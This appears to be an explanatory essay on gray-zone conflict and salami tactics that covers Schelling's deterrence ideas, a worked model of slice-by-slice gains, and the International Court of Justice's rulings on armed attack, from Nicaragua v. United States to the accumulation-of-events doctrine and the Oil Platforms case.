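# Gray-zone conflict and salami tactics below the threshold of armed attack

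## Gray-zone conflict, salami tactics and the lines they stay below

Gray-zone conflict is hostile action between states that goes beyond ordinary rivalry but that the acting state tries to keep below the point at which its rival would respond with military force. For example, a coast guard may crowd a neighbor's boats off a reef for years, or an intelligence service may pay local criminals to burn a warehouse abroad and deny all knowledge of it. The challenger is the state that wants to change the status quo, and the defender is the state or alliance that wants to keep it. The threshold is whatever would trigger war or a lawful armed reply, and it matters greatly who judges whether an act has reached it.

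Western researchers popularized the term "gray zone" in the 2010s, though the practice is ancient. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) describes activity that is coercive and aggressive but deliberately kept short of open interstate war, and attributes it mostly to powers that want to revise some part of the international order. US intelligence agencies settled on a common definition only in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary that Congress had ordered. It defines a gray-zone campaign as a state's deliberate use of coercion or subversion, "intended to remain below the perceived threshold for direct armed conflict". The word "perceived" is important because the defender sets the threshold and the challenger has to guess where it is.

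### Slices and accomplished facts

Salami tactics are a way of taking a large gain in slices, each too small to be worth fighting over. The phrase comes from domestic politics. In April 1952 TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* reported how Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader, had explained his party's rise to power. The communists won only 17 percent of the vote in the free election of 1945, against 56.5 percent for the Smallholders' Party, but they sat in a coalition and had the backing of the occupying Soviet army. Rákosi's method was "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami". The party first asked for state control of the banks, and only later for the nationalization of three big ones. Land reform initially spared farms of less than 171 acres. The exception was the Interior Ministry with its secret police, which the communists controlled completely from the start.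 Rákosi probably gave himself too much credit as a planner, since the pace of the takeover followed Soviet policy, which hardened as the Cold War developed.

The economist Thomas Schelling brought the idea into the study of deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), he credited its invention to a child. A child told to keep out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, which does not yet count as going in. If the parent allows this, he stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out. Before long the parent is shouting at him to stay within view.

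Schelling's explanation was that most commitments have vague limits. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers stray across its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A challenger can probe, claim an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise continue until the trespass has become a precedent. Schelling thought the method could fail. The Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time but misjudged how much the United States would tolerate, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold.

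A fait accompli is a gain that a state takes at once and without consent, leaving the other side to accept it or escalate. This favors the state that made the gain, because the defender must now start a fight to get back what it had. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as repeated, limited faits accomplis in a lasting rivalry.

Salami tactics and faits accomplis can also occur separately. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, sorts faits accomplis by whether they are gradual or decisive and whether they involve a threat. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 was a single decisive step made without a threat, though it led to an Israeli invasion that President Nasser probably did not intend. Salami tactics can work by threat. Rákosi's coalition partners agreed to each demand under pressure from a foreign army, so it is hard to say he gained without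 their consent. The case that gave salami tactics their name therefore barely fits a strict reading of Maass's definition.

### Legal and political thresholds

Some thresholds are legal. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. States using this right must report to the Council immediately. The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack", but the International Court of Justice treats an armed attack as graver than other uses of force. Some force is therefore unlawful but not grave enough to justify force in self-defence.

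Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* uses the same threshold as the UN Charter, an armed attack. The members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each must then assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may but need not include armed force. Article 6 extends the protection to members' forces, ships and aircraft in a defined area that includes the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Article 4 covers lesser dangers by having the allies consult whenever any of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened.

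No formula determines when an incident becomes an armed attack. In *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, a 2026 crisis playbook from the Council on Foreign Relations, Diaz reports NATO's position that a hybrid attack (the alliance's usual term for hostile acts of this sort) can reach that level. The decision is always political, made first by the victim and then by its allies. CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, a think-tank commentary, reads Article 5 as requiring all the allies to vote on whether an armed attack has occurred, although the article sets out no voting procedure. Either way, a challenger that wants to stay below the Article 5 threshold has to predict how a group of governments will judge its actions.

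Other thresholds are political from the outset. A red line is an act that a defender has said it would treat as cause for war or another grave response, or that others believe it would. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as contests in which the defender draws red lines to deter faits accomplis and the challenger looks for gray areas in them that offer "ways to advance without attacking". The Russia analyst Nigel Gould-Davies thinks "red line" is a bad metaphor because it suggests a fixed limit, when what a state will not accept can change quickly and radically. The American warning over Syria's chemical weapons made famous another dispute, over whether a defender does better to draw its line clearly or leave it vague.

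A defender can mark its line physically with a tripwire, a small force placed so that a challenger must attack it to advance, risking a wider war. Where reliable tripwires are unavailable, Schelling suggested, a reputation for occasional unreasonable reactions may provide some of the same deterrence. The challenger, in turn, can use substitution, switching to a means, agent or target that the rule does not mention. The Atlantic Council's *NATO allies need a plan for addressing threats below the threshold of war*, a 2026 commentary, treats this adaptability as a defining feature of gray-zone aggression, since a state that has been attacking telecommunications masts may next attack something nobody has thought to guard.

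### A salami in ten slices

Suppose a defender holds something it values at 30, and a challenger can take it in ten slices worth 3 each. Fighting would mean losses of 10 for the defender. If the defender judges each slice alone, it never fights, because it would lose 10 to save 3. It eventually loses all 30, when it could have lost only 10 by fighting.

A defender who looks ahead also counts the slices it could lose later. If fighting over a slice saves that slice and all the later ones but recovers nothing already lost, the defender has 3 × (11 − *n*) at stake at slice *n*. That is 30 at the first slice, 12 at the seventh and 9 at the eighth. It should fight at any point up to the seventh, and sooner is better because it loses another 3 with each slice it waits. From the eighth on, the remaining slices are worth less than the defender would lose by fighting, so it should concede them.

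Slicing therefore works only if the defender is unsure whether more slices will follow or whether fighting would stop them. Suppose fighting is sure to work, but the challenger may either take everything or stop after the present slice. Fighting at the first slice saves the defender 3 for certain and another 27 with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile if 3 + 27*p* is more than 10, that is, if *p* is above 26 percent. If the defender is instead sure the rest will follow but unsure that fighting would prevent it, fighting at the first slice is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than one in three.

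| Slice being taken | Value at stake if all the rest would follow | Fight if the chance of further slices exceeds | Fight if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 26% | 33% |
| 4th | 21 | 39% | 48% |
| 7th | 12 | 78% | 83% |
| 8th | 9 | never | never |

Each slice makes the pattern clearer, but it also leaves less to save, so the defender needs to be surer of the pattern before fighting. The expected losses from fighting matter even more. If they are 25 instead of 10, a defender with perfect foresight should fight only over the first or second slice. A defender who is unsure of the challenger's plans needs to be 81 percent sure of them to fight over the first. If the losses are above 30, the defender should never fight, which is why the tactic suits rivals who both dread a major war.

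Maass reaches the same rule with a formal model, in which the defender gives way when the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save. A challenger therefore gains by making its conquests hard to undo, threatening to hit back if the defender retaliates, and appearing to want nothing more. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by the accepted principle of national self-determination, and a government can always blame a trespass on private citizens. Rákosi kept his party's final aim, the dictatorship of the proletariat, out of wide discussion because it would have alarmed his partners, and he observed that no armed revolt was possible with Soviet troops in the country. But the more often and more brazenly a challenger takes slices, the harder it becomes to believe that the latest one is the last.

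Maass's model also allows replies other than war. If a reply lowers the defender's payoff by 2 but reliably saves a slice worth 3, the defender gains by making it every time, even without looking ahead. Candidates include sanctions and countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that international law permits in response to another state's breach. But such replies may not be reliable. A sanction, for example, may punish a seizure without reversing it.

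### The quarrel over the label

Critics complained early that "gray zone" covers too much. Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*, thought it bizarre to apply one term to Russian operations, Chinese territorial disputes, the civil wars in Iraq and Syria, and Boko Haram's terrorism in Nigeria. He also thought the term renamed two older ideas: limited war, in which the parties restrain the fighting, and compellence, the use of pressure to make a rival change course. A week later the political scientist Michael Mazarr defended the concept in RAND's *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015). Elkus replied in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015) that Mazarr had conceded his main points and that the idea remained "hopelessly muddled".

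The National Intelligence Council later conceded much of this. It found that existing definitions relied on undefined phrases such as "ordinary statecraft", and that analysts had applied the label to activities as different as nuclear weapons development and the theft of intellectual property. It proposed a stricter vocabulary that applies to every country. To count as part of a gray-zone campaign, an act should be carried out by a state or its agents against another state or a multilateral body, and should serve a political or security goal. Those responsible should intend it to stay short of sustained combat while causing physical effects or a substantial political change, and they should knowingly violate international norms or exploit their absence. This is an improvement, but much of the definition depends on intentions that outsiders can rarely see, and the council's list of possible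 gray-zone activities still ranges from assassination to embargoes.

Diaz defines gray-zone conflict much more narrowly, as deniable acts of violence. That category is usable, but it excludes the Chinese coast guard's actions in the South China Sea, because nobody doubts who sends the ships. A definition narrow enough to satisfy Elkus will probably exclude some case that most people in the field consider typical.

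The term "hybrid warfare" has worse problems. According to the Atlantic Council commentary, Frank Hoffman, who coined "hybrid war", was writing in 2007 about enemies who would combine conventional and irregular fighting, which does not describe cutting a cable in peacetime. Sokov (2025), in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare*, objects that Western writers now apply the term to nearly everything Russia does abroad, so that it explains nothing. He would keep it for operations that mix many instruments with a limited use of force, which excludes both propaganda by itself and the full-scale war in Ukraine. The intelligence council defines it differently, reserving it for gray-zone acts coordinated with conventional military operations. Maass's approach seems the most practical. He accepts that both umbrella terms refer to something real but finds them too broad to guide policy, so he studies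 a single tactic.

Democracies use these means too. Maass's main historical case is the United States' piecemeal annexation of Florida from Spain in the 1810s, and he also mentions Israel's settlements in the West Bank and Indian and Pakistani efforts to shift the status quo in Kashmir. Early in the Cold War, the American diplomat George Kennan urged his government to organize for "political warfare", meaning every means short of war. Sokov argues that Russia borrowed much of its hybrid method from American practice in the Balkans, Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Chinese and Russian leaders often describe their conduct as imitating or countering American conduct. This description is convenient for them, but according to the intelligence council they accuse Washington of such behavior in private as well as in public.

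## Nicaragua v. United States: the gap between unlawful force and armed attack

The distinction between an armed attack and lesser unlawful force comes mainly from *Nicaragua v. United States*, a judgment of the UN's principal court, the International Court of Justice (1986). The dispute itself belonged to the gray zone, because each government accused the other of fighting through rebels and denied at least part of what it was doing.

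### Contras, mines and arms for El Salvador

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, drove out Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza. The United States gave the new government aid but suspended it in January 1981 over reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Later that year Washington began supporting the contras, Nicaraguan rebels who included many former members of Somoza's National Guard. The program was initially covert, but by 1983 Congress was openly funding it.

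The CIA also ran its own operations with Latin American recruits, whom it reportedly called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". They attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base from speedboats, with a CIA-supplied mother ship. Their raid on the port of Corinto in October 1983 destroyed five oil storage tanks. In early 1984 they mined three ports, and the United States did not warn shipping. Nicaragua claimed that the mines killed two people, wounded 14 and damaged or destroyed 12 vessels. A former contra leader, Edgar Chamorro, swore that a CIA official had told him to claim that his group had laid the mines, though it had played no part. That May President Reagan told an interviewer that the mines were homemade, that they "couldn't sink a ship" and that Nicaraguan rebels had planted them.

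Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States replied that it was acting in collective self-defence, because El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica had asked for help against Nicaraguan aggression. After the International Court of Justice decided that it could hear the case, the United States called the decision "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and took no further part, so the judges had to rule on secret operations without its participation. An American reservation also stopped them from applying the UN Charter directly, so they relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. They found that the Charter and customary law had much the same rules on the use of force.

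The evidence about El Salvador was mixed. Nicaragua called a former CIA analyst, David MacMichael, as a witness to rebut the American allegations, but he conceded that he believed the Nicaraguan government had been involved in supplying arms in late 1980 and early 1981. In 1983, a congressional intelligence committee had reported that the Salvadoran insurgents ran command posts and supply lines from Nicaragua with the leadership's approval. The judges accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua intermittently until early 1981. They were not satisfied that any significant flow had continued after that, or that the government was responsible for it.

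### The scale and effects test

The judges rejected the American plea even assuming that Nicaragua had sent the weapons, so these doubts did not decide the case. Their reasoning begins in paragraph 191 of the judgment, where they distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which constitute an armed attack, from less grave forms. To describe the less grave forms, they drew on a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that forbids, for example, forcible reprisals and help for armed rebels in another country.

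Under paragraph 195, an armed attack includes an invasion by regular troops. It also includes sending armed bands across a border if the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have counted as an armed attack had regular troops carried it out. If the same operation by regular troops would have been "a mere frontier incident", it is not an armed attack when irregulars carry it out either. A state therefore gains no legal advantage under this test by replacing its soldiers with mercenaries.

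In the same paragraph, the judges also held that a state does not commit an armed attack if, instead of sending fighters, it gives rebels weapons or "logistical or other support", though this may be a threat or use of force or an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. They explained this only briefly, but the distinction seems to depend on whose operation it is. A state that sends a band of fighters is attacking through them, whereas a state that supplies an existing rebellion is contributing to violence that others have chosen and will direct. In paragraph 230, the judges applied the rule to El Salvador and concluded that even the peak flow of arms would not have been an armed attack.

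The judges graded American conduct in the same way. Arming and training the contras, mining the ports and raiding the oil depots were unlawful uses of force, while merely funding the contras was only an unlawful intervention. The judges did not regard large American exercises near the Nicaraguan border as an unlawful threat. Nor did they think that cutting aid or imposing a trade embargo breached the customary rule against intervention, though the embargo did break a commercial treaty. A government that reads the judgment closely can learn a good deal about how far it can go before any state may lawfully respond with force.

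The judges also ruled that the victim must itself conclude that it has suffered an armed attack, and must ask for help, before an ally can use force on its behalf. El Salvador did both publicly only in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. That April it had complained to the Security Council of Nicaraguan intervention without mentioning an armed attack. The United States had also not sent the Council the report that Article 51 requires. The judges treated this behavior as evidence that nobody at the time had believed there was an armed attack.

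The American claim of self-defence would probably have failed anyway. El Salvador had already beaten off the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, months before the United States acted, so the judges did not consider the American measures necessary. They also found the mining and the port raids out of proportion to any aid the Salvadoran rebels had received. They rejected the claim by twelve votes to three, and by the same majority ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations. The United States did not comply, and in October 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case.

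### What the victim of lesser force may do

According to paragraph 249, the acts alleged against Nicaragua could have justified only "proportionate counter-measures" by the states that suffered them. For instance, El Salvador might have suspended its treaty obligations toward Nicaragua. It could also have gone to the Security Council, and it was free to fight the rebels on its own soil, which involves no force against another state. Its allies had fewer options, because under paragraph 211 states have no right of collective armed response to acts short of an armed attack, and under paragraph 249 such acts do not justify countermeasures by third states, especially forcible ones.

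In paragraph 210, the judges declined to decide what a victim state may do directly against a state that uses force against it short of an armed attack, because they were bound to rule only on points essential to the dispute. They did not say whether the victim's countermeasures had to be peaceful. *Original Sin Reaffirmed* (Kowalski, 2016) describes how lawyers have disagreed on this point. John Hargrove thought the judges had "strongly suggested" that force was possible, and Abdulqawi Yusuf, himself a judge of the Court, found that a reasonable assumption. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became a judge there, read the same words as covering only peaceful measures.

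Later texts support Higgins. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, excluded all force from countermeasures. The Institut de droit international, an association of leading scholars, stated in 2007 that self-defence requires an attack of some gravity and that lesser force permits only lawful countermeasures. But it added that the victim may take "strictly necessary police measures to repel an attack". The scope of these measures is unclear. They probably include returning fire from one's own side of a border, but may not include pursuit across it.

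### The dissenting judges

Robert Jennings, the British judge, agreed in his dissent that supplying weapons is not in itself an armed attack, but he thought the International Court of Justice went much too far in excluding weapons combined with logistical and other support. He cited a dictionary definition of logistics as moving, lodging and supplying troops. If a state could do all that for a rebel army, and give it "other support" as well, without committing an armed attack, he found it hard to see what short of a direct attack by the state's own forces would ever permit a forcible response.

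Jennings called this "neither realistic nor just" in a world where rival powers constantly sponsor one another's rebels. The drafters of the Charter had expected the Security Council to use force against aggressors, but that system had never come into effect. He therefore thought it dangerous to define self-defence too narrowly, because victims would have no right to use force and no UN force to protect them. He also thought it unrealistic to require a formal declaration and request. Yet he accepted that states can abuse collective self-defence, and said the United States could hardly complain about the findings of fact when it had refused to appear.

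In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1986), the American judge Stephen Schwebel concluded that Nicaragua's material support for the Salvadoran insurgents was "legally tantamount" to an armed attack. He thought the majority had misapplied the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which covers a state's "substantial involvement" in sending armed bands as well as the sending itself. He also doubted that the right of self-defence exists only after an armed attack.

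The dissenters' approach has a serious problem. If arming, training and supplying rebels is an armed attack, then the United States was attacking Nicaragua through the contras, and Nicaragua could have asked Cuba or the Soviet Union to defend it by force. Schwebel avoided this result by finding that Nicaragua had used force first and was therefore the aggressor. But in such conflicts both sides usually say the other started it, and no court is available to settle the matter during the fighting.

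### Should any unlawful force permit self-defence?

During the case, the judges noted that Washington had not claimed a right to use force against anything less than an armed attack. American officials have since taken a broader position, which they describe as long-standing. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2012 speech that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, and the Pentagon's law of war manual repeats this. On the American view, there is no gap between unlawful force and armed attack, although any response must still be necessary and proportionate.

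William Taft, one of Koh's predecessors, made the main policy argument against a gravity requirement in 2004. He wrote that it would encourage states to make a series of small attacks in the hope of avoiding a forcible response, and would lead victims to wait until the violence was severe and then respond on a larger scale. This is essentially the salami problem, because a challenger has less reason to fear that a defender will fight over any single slice if the defender may not lawfully do so.

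Kowalski reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that the judges announced the gravity test without examining what states did or believed, and that the practice before 1986 was sparse and ambiguous. He finds little basis for the test beyond the suggestions of two scholars in the 1960s. The test has also been applied inconsistently since. On his reading, the same court implied in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment that an attack on a single merchant ship could be an armed attack, though a border skirmish that killed several people might not be.

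Kowalski would treat every unlawful use of armed force as an armed attack. The attack's gravity would still matter, but only in deciding how much force the victim needs and whether its reply is proportionate. After a very slight attack, the victim might not need to use force. He admits that necessity and proportionality are also imprecise, and that his proposal would mean overturning an interpretation that most courts and scholars accept.

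Kowalski also opposes a gravity test at the lower threshold. Some lawyers hold that very small uses of force fall outside Article 2(4). The fact-finding mission on the 2008 war in Georgia suggested that a brief raid to rescue a state's own nationals abroad might be too minor to be covered. Tom Ruys, whose survey of state practice Kowalski cites, rejected this idea in 2014, arguing that the prohibition covers even small deliberate clashes between states. Kowalski and Ruys seem right. If the prohibition did not cover minimal force, a challenger could use it without breaking the Charter's central rule, and a defender might claim the same freedom.

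The argument for keeping the gap is that it slows escalation. In a typical border clash, each side believes the other fired first. If every exchange of fire is an armed attack, both governments can claim self-defence and ask their allies to join in. In a standard commentary on the Charter, quoted by Kowalski, Albrecht Randelzhofer wrote that the drafters had undoubtedly intended to leave some victims without the right to respond with force, since they wanted to exclude the use of force by individual states as far as possible. But he found the result unsatisfactory and doubted that it made much sense even for security.

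The war between Eritrea and Ethiopia offers some evidence. In May 1998, after several days of small clashes near the disputed town of Badme, Eritrea attacked with at least two brigades, supported by tanks and artillery. A claims commission rejected Eritrea's plea of self-defence in 2005, holding that local encounters between small infantry units were not an armed attack, even when people died. Under the gravity test, Eritrea therefore had no legal excuse for turning a skirmish into a war. However, the ruling came five years after the fighting had ended, and there is little sign that the test restrained anyone at the time. Kowalski could also reply that the Eritrean offensive was plainly disproportionate anyway.

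Proportionality is a weaker substitute for the gap where allies are concerned. It limits the amount of force but not the number of states that may use it, and even a small, proportionate intervention by a great power can make a local quarrel much more dangerous. This was the situation in Central America in the 1980s. The gap is therefore easier to justify as a rule about third states than as a rule about the victim, which is under fire and may have no effective peaceful remedy.

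### Judge Simma's middle course

Bruno Simma, a German judge of the Court, proposed a rule along these lines in his separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*. In his view, a state facing a full armed attack may use the whole range of lawful self-defence, with its allies' help. Against smaller military attacks, such as those on individual ships, it may take proportionate defensive measures that include force, but its allies may not take part. These measures must stay well short of full self-defence, and the limits of necessity, proportionality and immediacy apply especially strictly. Simma argued that the judges of 1986 could not have meant only peaceful measures when they wrote of proportionate countermeasures by the victim.

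Kowalski objects that Simma's rule creates a loosely defined class of lawful force outside Article 51 and so weakens the general prohibition. The rule also conflicts with the International Law Commission's articles, at least if the measures are called countermeasures. The objection has some weight, since a state claiming to act outside Article 51 could also deny any duty to report to the Security Council. But Kowalski's own proposal would allow the victim at least as much force, and because he would classify every small clash as an armed attack, it seems to follow that allies could join in too. Simma's rule keeps the useful bar on allies using force and gives up only the ban on limited force by the victim, which states under attack are least likely to obey.

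### Cyber operations

A cyber operation can do great harm without any troops, weapons or explosions, so it is not obvious how to classify it. Most governments that have published a position compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that if it is unlawful to bomb an air traffic control tower and bring down airliners, it is also unlawful to disable the tower's computers with the same lethal result. The African Union's 2024 common position also compares cyber operations with conventional acts of violence.

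The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study by an international group of lawyers convened by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, adopted the scale and effects test. Following the ruling on the contras, its contributors considered that a state uses force if it gives an organized group malware and trains it to attack another state's systems, but not if it only funds the group. They found it harder to classify Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, though some thought it amounted to an armed attack.

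States disagree most about operations that destroy nothing physical. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. The same year, the Dutch government saw no international consensus on operations that have very serious consequences but cause no deaths or physical destruction. Norway suggested in 2021 that digital sabotage of a country's banking system might amount to a use of force, which is a lower threshold. What counts as force matters much more on the American view that there is no gap between force and armed attack, because any use of force could then justify a military reply. A government that holds this view therefore has a reason to define force in cyberspace cautiously.

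In practice, states have answered cyberattacks without force. In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack that disrupted the Albanian government's online services. It cut diplomatic relations and expelled the Iranian embassy's staff. Both measures are unfriendly but lawful in any circumstances. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but decided against it.

A small state may have few peaceful measures that would trouble a large one, and some governments now want allies to be able to help. Estonia in 2019 and Costa Rica in 2023 declared that states not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of the victim of a cyber operation. France rejects such collective countermeasures, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support them. The Estonian position is hard to reconcile with paragraph 249, but it would reduce the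 harm the gap does to weak victims without permitting any force.

### Three incidents compared

Suppose that state A acts against state B in three ways of increasing gravity:

1. A's border patrol crosses a river into B, kills two guards and goes home.
2. A arms, trains and supplies a rebel army in B and lets it run its headquarters from A's territory.
3. A sends 600 irregulars, who seize a town in B and kill dozens of people.

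All three are unlawful, and few deny that B's guards may shoot back while under fire. The views differ on whether B may then use force against A, and whether B's allies may do so at its request.

| View | Border patrol | Support for rebels | Seizure of a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in 1986 | B: countermeasures, with force left open. Allies: no force | B: countermeasures, with force left open. Allies: no force | B and allies: force |
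| Jennings and Schwebel | Unclear | B and allies: force | B and allies: force |
| United States | B and allies: force, if necessary and proportionate | B and allies: force, if necessary and proportionate | B and allies: force, if necessary and proportionate |
| Kowalski | B and allies: force, but perhaps none is necessary once the patrol has left | B and allies: force in proportion to the support | B and allies: force in proportion to the seizure |
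| Simma | B: limited and immediate force. Allies: no force | B: probably limited force. Allies: no force | B and allies: force |

On the majority's view, A's best choice is usually to support the rebels. That support can do B more harm over several years than the loss of a town, yet it gives B's allies no right to use force. A benefits most when B is weak and its allies are strong, as with El Salvador and the United States. If B is powerful enough to hurt A with countermeasures alone, the gap protects A much less.

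## Counting small attacks together: the accumulation-of-events doctrine

Under the gravity test of 1986, twenty raids that each kill two people could all pass as frontier incidents, even if together they do more harm than the seizure of a town. The accumulation-of-events doctrine addresses this by assessing the raids as a series. Lobo (2018), in *One Piece at a Time*, cites the international lawyer Tom Ruys, who explains that linked incidents may amount to an armed attack even if each is too slight to count as one. Lobo compares the challenger to someone who steals a chess set one piece at a time. It is clear long before the last piece is gone that the thief wants the whole set, and the punishment should reflect that aim rather than the loss of a single piece.

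Lawyers also call this doctrine the needle-prick or pinprick theory. It lets a defending state add up the harm from small attacks until the total is grave enough to count as an armed attack, and treat the attack as still going on between raids. The second point matters because a state that strikes back between raids otherwise seems to be taking revenge. Even a government that rejects the gravity test, as the US government does, may need the doctrine to argue that an attack is still going on.

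### Israel's raids and the Security Council

Tibori Szabó (2010), in *Anticipatory action in self-defence*, traces the argument to Israel's invasion of Sinai in 1956. Egypt had been supporting the fedayeen, irregular fighters who raided Israel and returned across the border. Ambassador Abba Eban told the UN General Assembly that Egypt wanted the frontier to be "a one-way street", and Israel claimed that the long series of raids amounted to an armed attack. In March 1969, after striking deep inside Jordan, Israel told the Security Council that it had recorded more than 200 sabotage raids and firing attacks since the start of the year, which had killed eight Israelis and wounded 61.

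The Council condemned the Israeli air attacks. That August, it also condemned raids on Lebanon, and it passed four more resolutions against Israeli operations there in 1970 and 1972. In the June 1972 debate, Belgium's delegate argued that a state may defend itself only against "a single case of armed aggression", which would rule out the doctrine.

Other governments had no more success with this argument. In 1964 Britain bombed a Yemeni fort in response to what it called a deliberate and increasing attack on the South Arabian Federation, and the Council condemned the bombing as a reprisal. The Council also rejected the claims of Portugal, which attacked Guinea, Senegal and Zambia between 1969 and 1971, and of South Africa, which attacked several of its neighbors in the following years. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an explosion at a West Berlin club. Ambassador Vernon Walters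 described the explosion as "only the latest in an ongoing pattern of attacks". Nine of the Council's 15 members voted to condemn the American raid, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then condemned the raid by 79 votes to 28.

This record is weaker evidence against the doctrine than it looks. Portugal was defending colonies and South Africa was defending apartheid, so the Council would probably have rejected their claims under any legal theory. In 1969 Finland objected to the loss of civilian life and France doubted that Israel's response was proportionate, but a state could raise either objection and still accept counting the raids together. Tibori Szabó sees the Council becoming less willing to condemn Israel by the 1980s. Part of that change was due to the United States, which vetoed a resolution on Lebanon in 1975, and its veto does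 not show that other members were persuaded.

According to Lobo, Ruys found that Russia, China, Lebanon, Iran, Iraq, Liberia and Sudan had also relied on the doctrine at some time, though he did not think the evidence was unequivocal. Other states have also invoked it against Lebanon and Iran.

### Three cases that left the question open

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) first touched on the doctrine in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (the Nicaragua case). The judges held Nicaragua responsible for certain raids into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. In paragraph 231, they wrote that they knew too little about the raids' circumstances or "possible motivations" to decide whether the raids amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. They did not have to decide, because neither country had behaved like the victim of an armed attack or asked the United States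 to defend it. The wording implies that several raids might together amount to an armed attack and that the motive behind them would matter.

Cameroon raised the same issue in *Land and Maritime Boundary* (2002), in which the ICJ settled its border dispute with Nigeria. Cameroon's account closely fits salami tactics. It said that as Lake Chad receded, Nigerian fishermen settled on Cameroonian land, then Nigerian soldiers began incursions, and by 1994 Nigeria held 18 villages and six islands. Cameroon also complained of incidents along the whole border between 1970 and 2001, and asked the court to rule on them together. Nigeria wanted a separate ruling on each incident, and brought counter-claims about Cameroonian incursions.

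The judges never chose between the two methods. They rejected both sides' lists of incidents because neither side had proved what happened or who was responsible. The claims concerned state responsibility rather than self-defence, so the ruling reveals little about Article 51, but it shows that counting incidents together does not help a state that cannot prove the individual incidents. The judges did order Nigeria to leave the territory they had found to be Cameroon's, and they saw no need to decide whether occupying it had been a wrongful act. A court that can determine who owns the land can therefore reverse gradual encroachment without counting the individual steps together.

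In the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda argued that its troops had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with that government's consent until September 1998 and had then acted in self-defence until July 1999. The attacks it complained of came from the Allied Democratic Forces, Ugandan rebels based in eastern Congo. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* points out that the majority accepted that a series of attacks had occurred. But the ICJ (2005) found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved, and added in paragraph 146 that even if the attacks could count cumulatively, they were still not attributable to Congo.

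Ruys reads the *Nicaragua*, *Congo* and *Oil Platforms* judgments as an implicit endorsement of the doctrine. That is a fair reading, since the judges would hardly keep mentioning a cumulative attack if they thought the idea absurd. However, they have never ruled that a series of lesser attacks can amount to an armed attack, or upheld a claim of self-defence on that ground.

### The *Oil Platforms* case

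The ICJ considered a list of incidents most closely in a case about the Iran-Iraq War. In 1984 Iraq began attacking tankers carrying Iranian oil, and over the next four years missiles, mines and aircraft hit ships of many countries in the Persian Gulf. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts about 550 attacks, more than a third of them reportedly by Iranian forces. In 1987 American warships were escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag.

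The United States blamed Iran for the following incidents that year:

- On 24 July a mine damaged the *Bridgeton*, a tanker under the American flag.
- On 10 August another mine hit the *Texaco Caribbean*, which had American owners but a different flag.
- American forces boarded an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*, and said they had caught it laying mines near Bahrain.
- On 8 October Iranian gunboats and an oil platform allegedly fired on American helicopters.
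- On 16 October a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a reflagged Kuwaiti tanker, in Kuwaiti waters and injured six of its crew.

Three days after the missile strike, four American destroyers approached the Reshadat oil complex. They warned the Iranians by radio to leave, shelled one platform, then boarded it and blew up what remained. They then wrecked a second platform as a "target of opportunity", though it was not in the original plan. Neither platform was producing oil at the time, because Iraq had already bombed the complex.

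On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine that injured ten sailors. Searchers found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. Four days later the United States attacked two more oil complexes, Salman and Nasr, as part of a much larger operation, Praying Mantis. According to the judges, the operation also destroyed two Iranian frigates. After both the October and April attacks, the United States reported to the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence and described the incident that prompted its response as the latest in a series.

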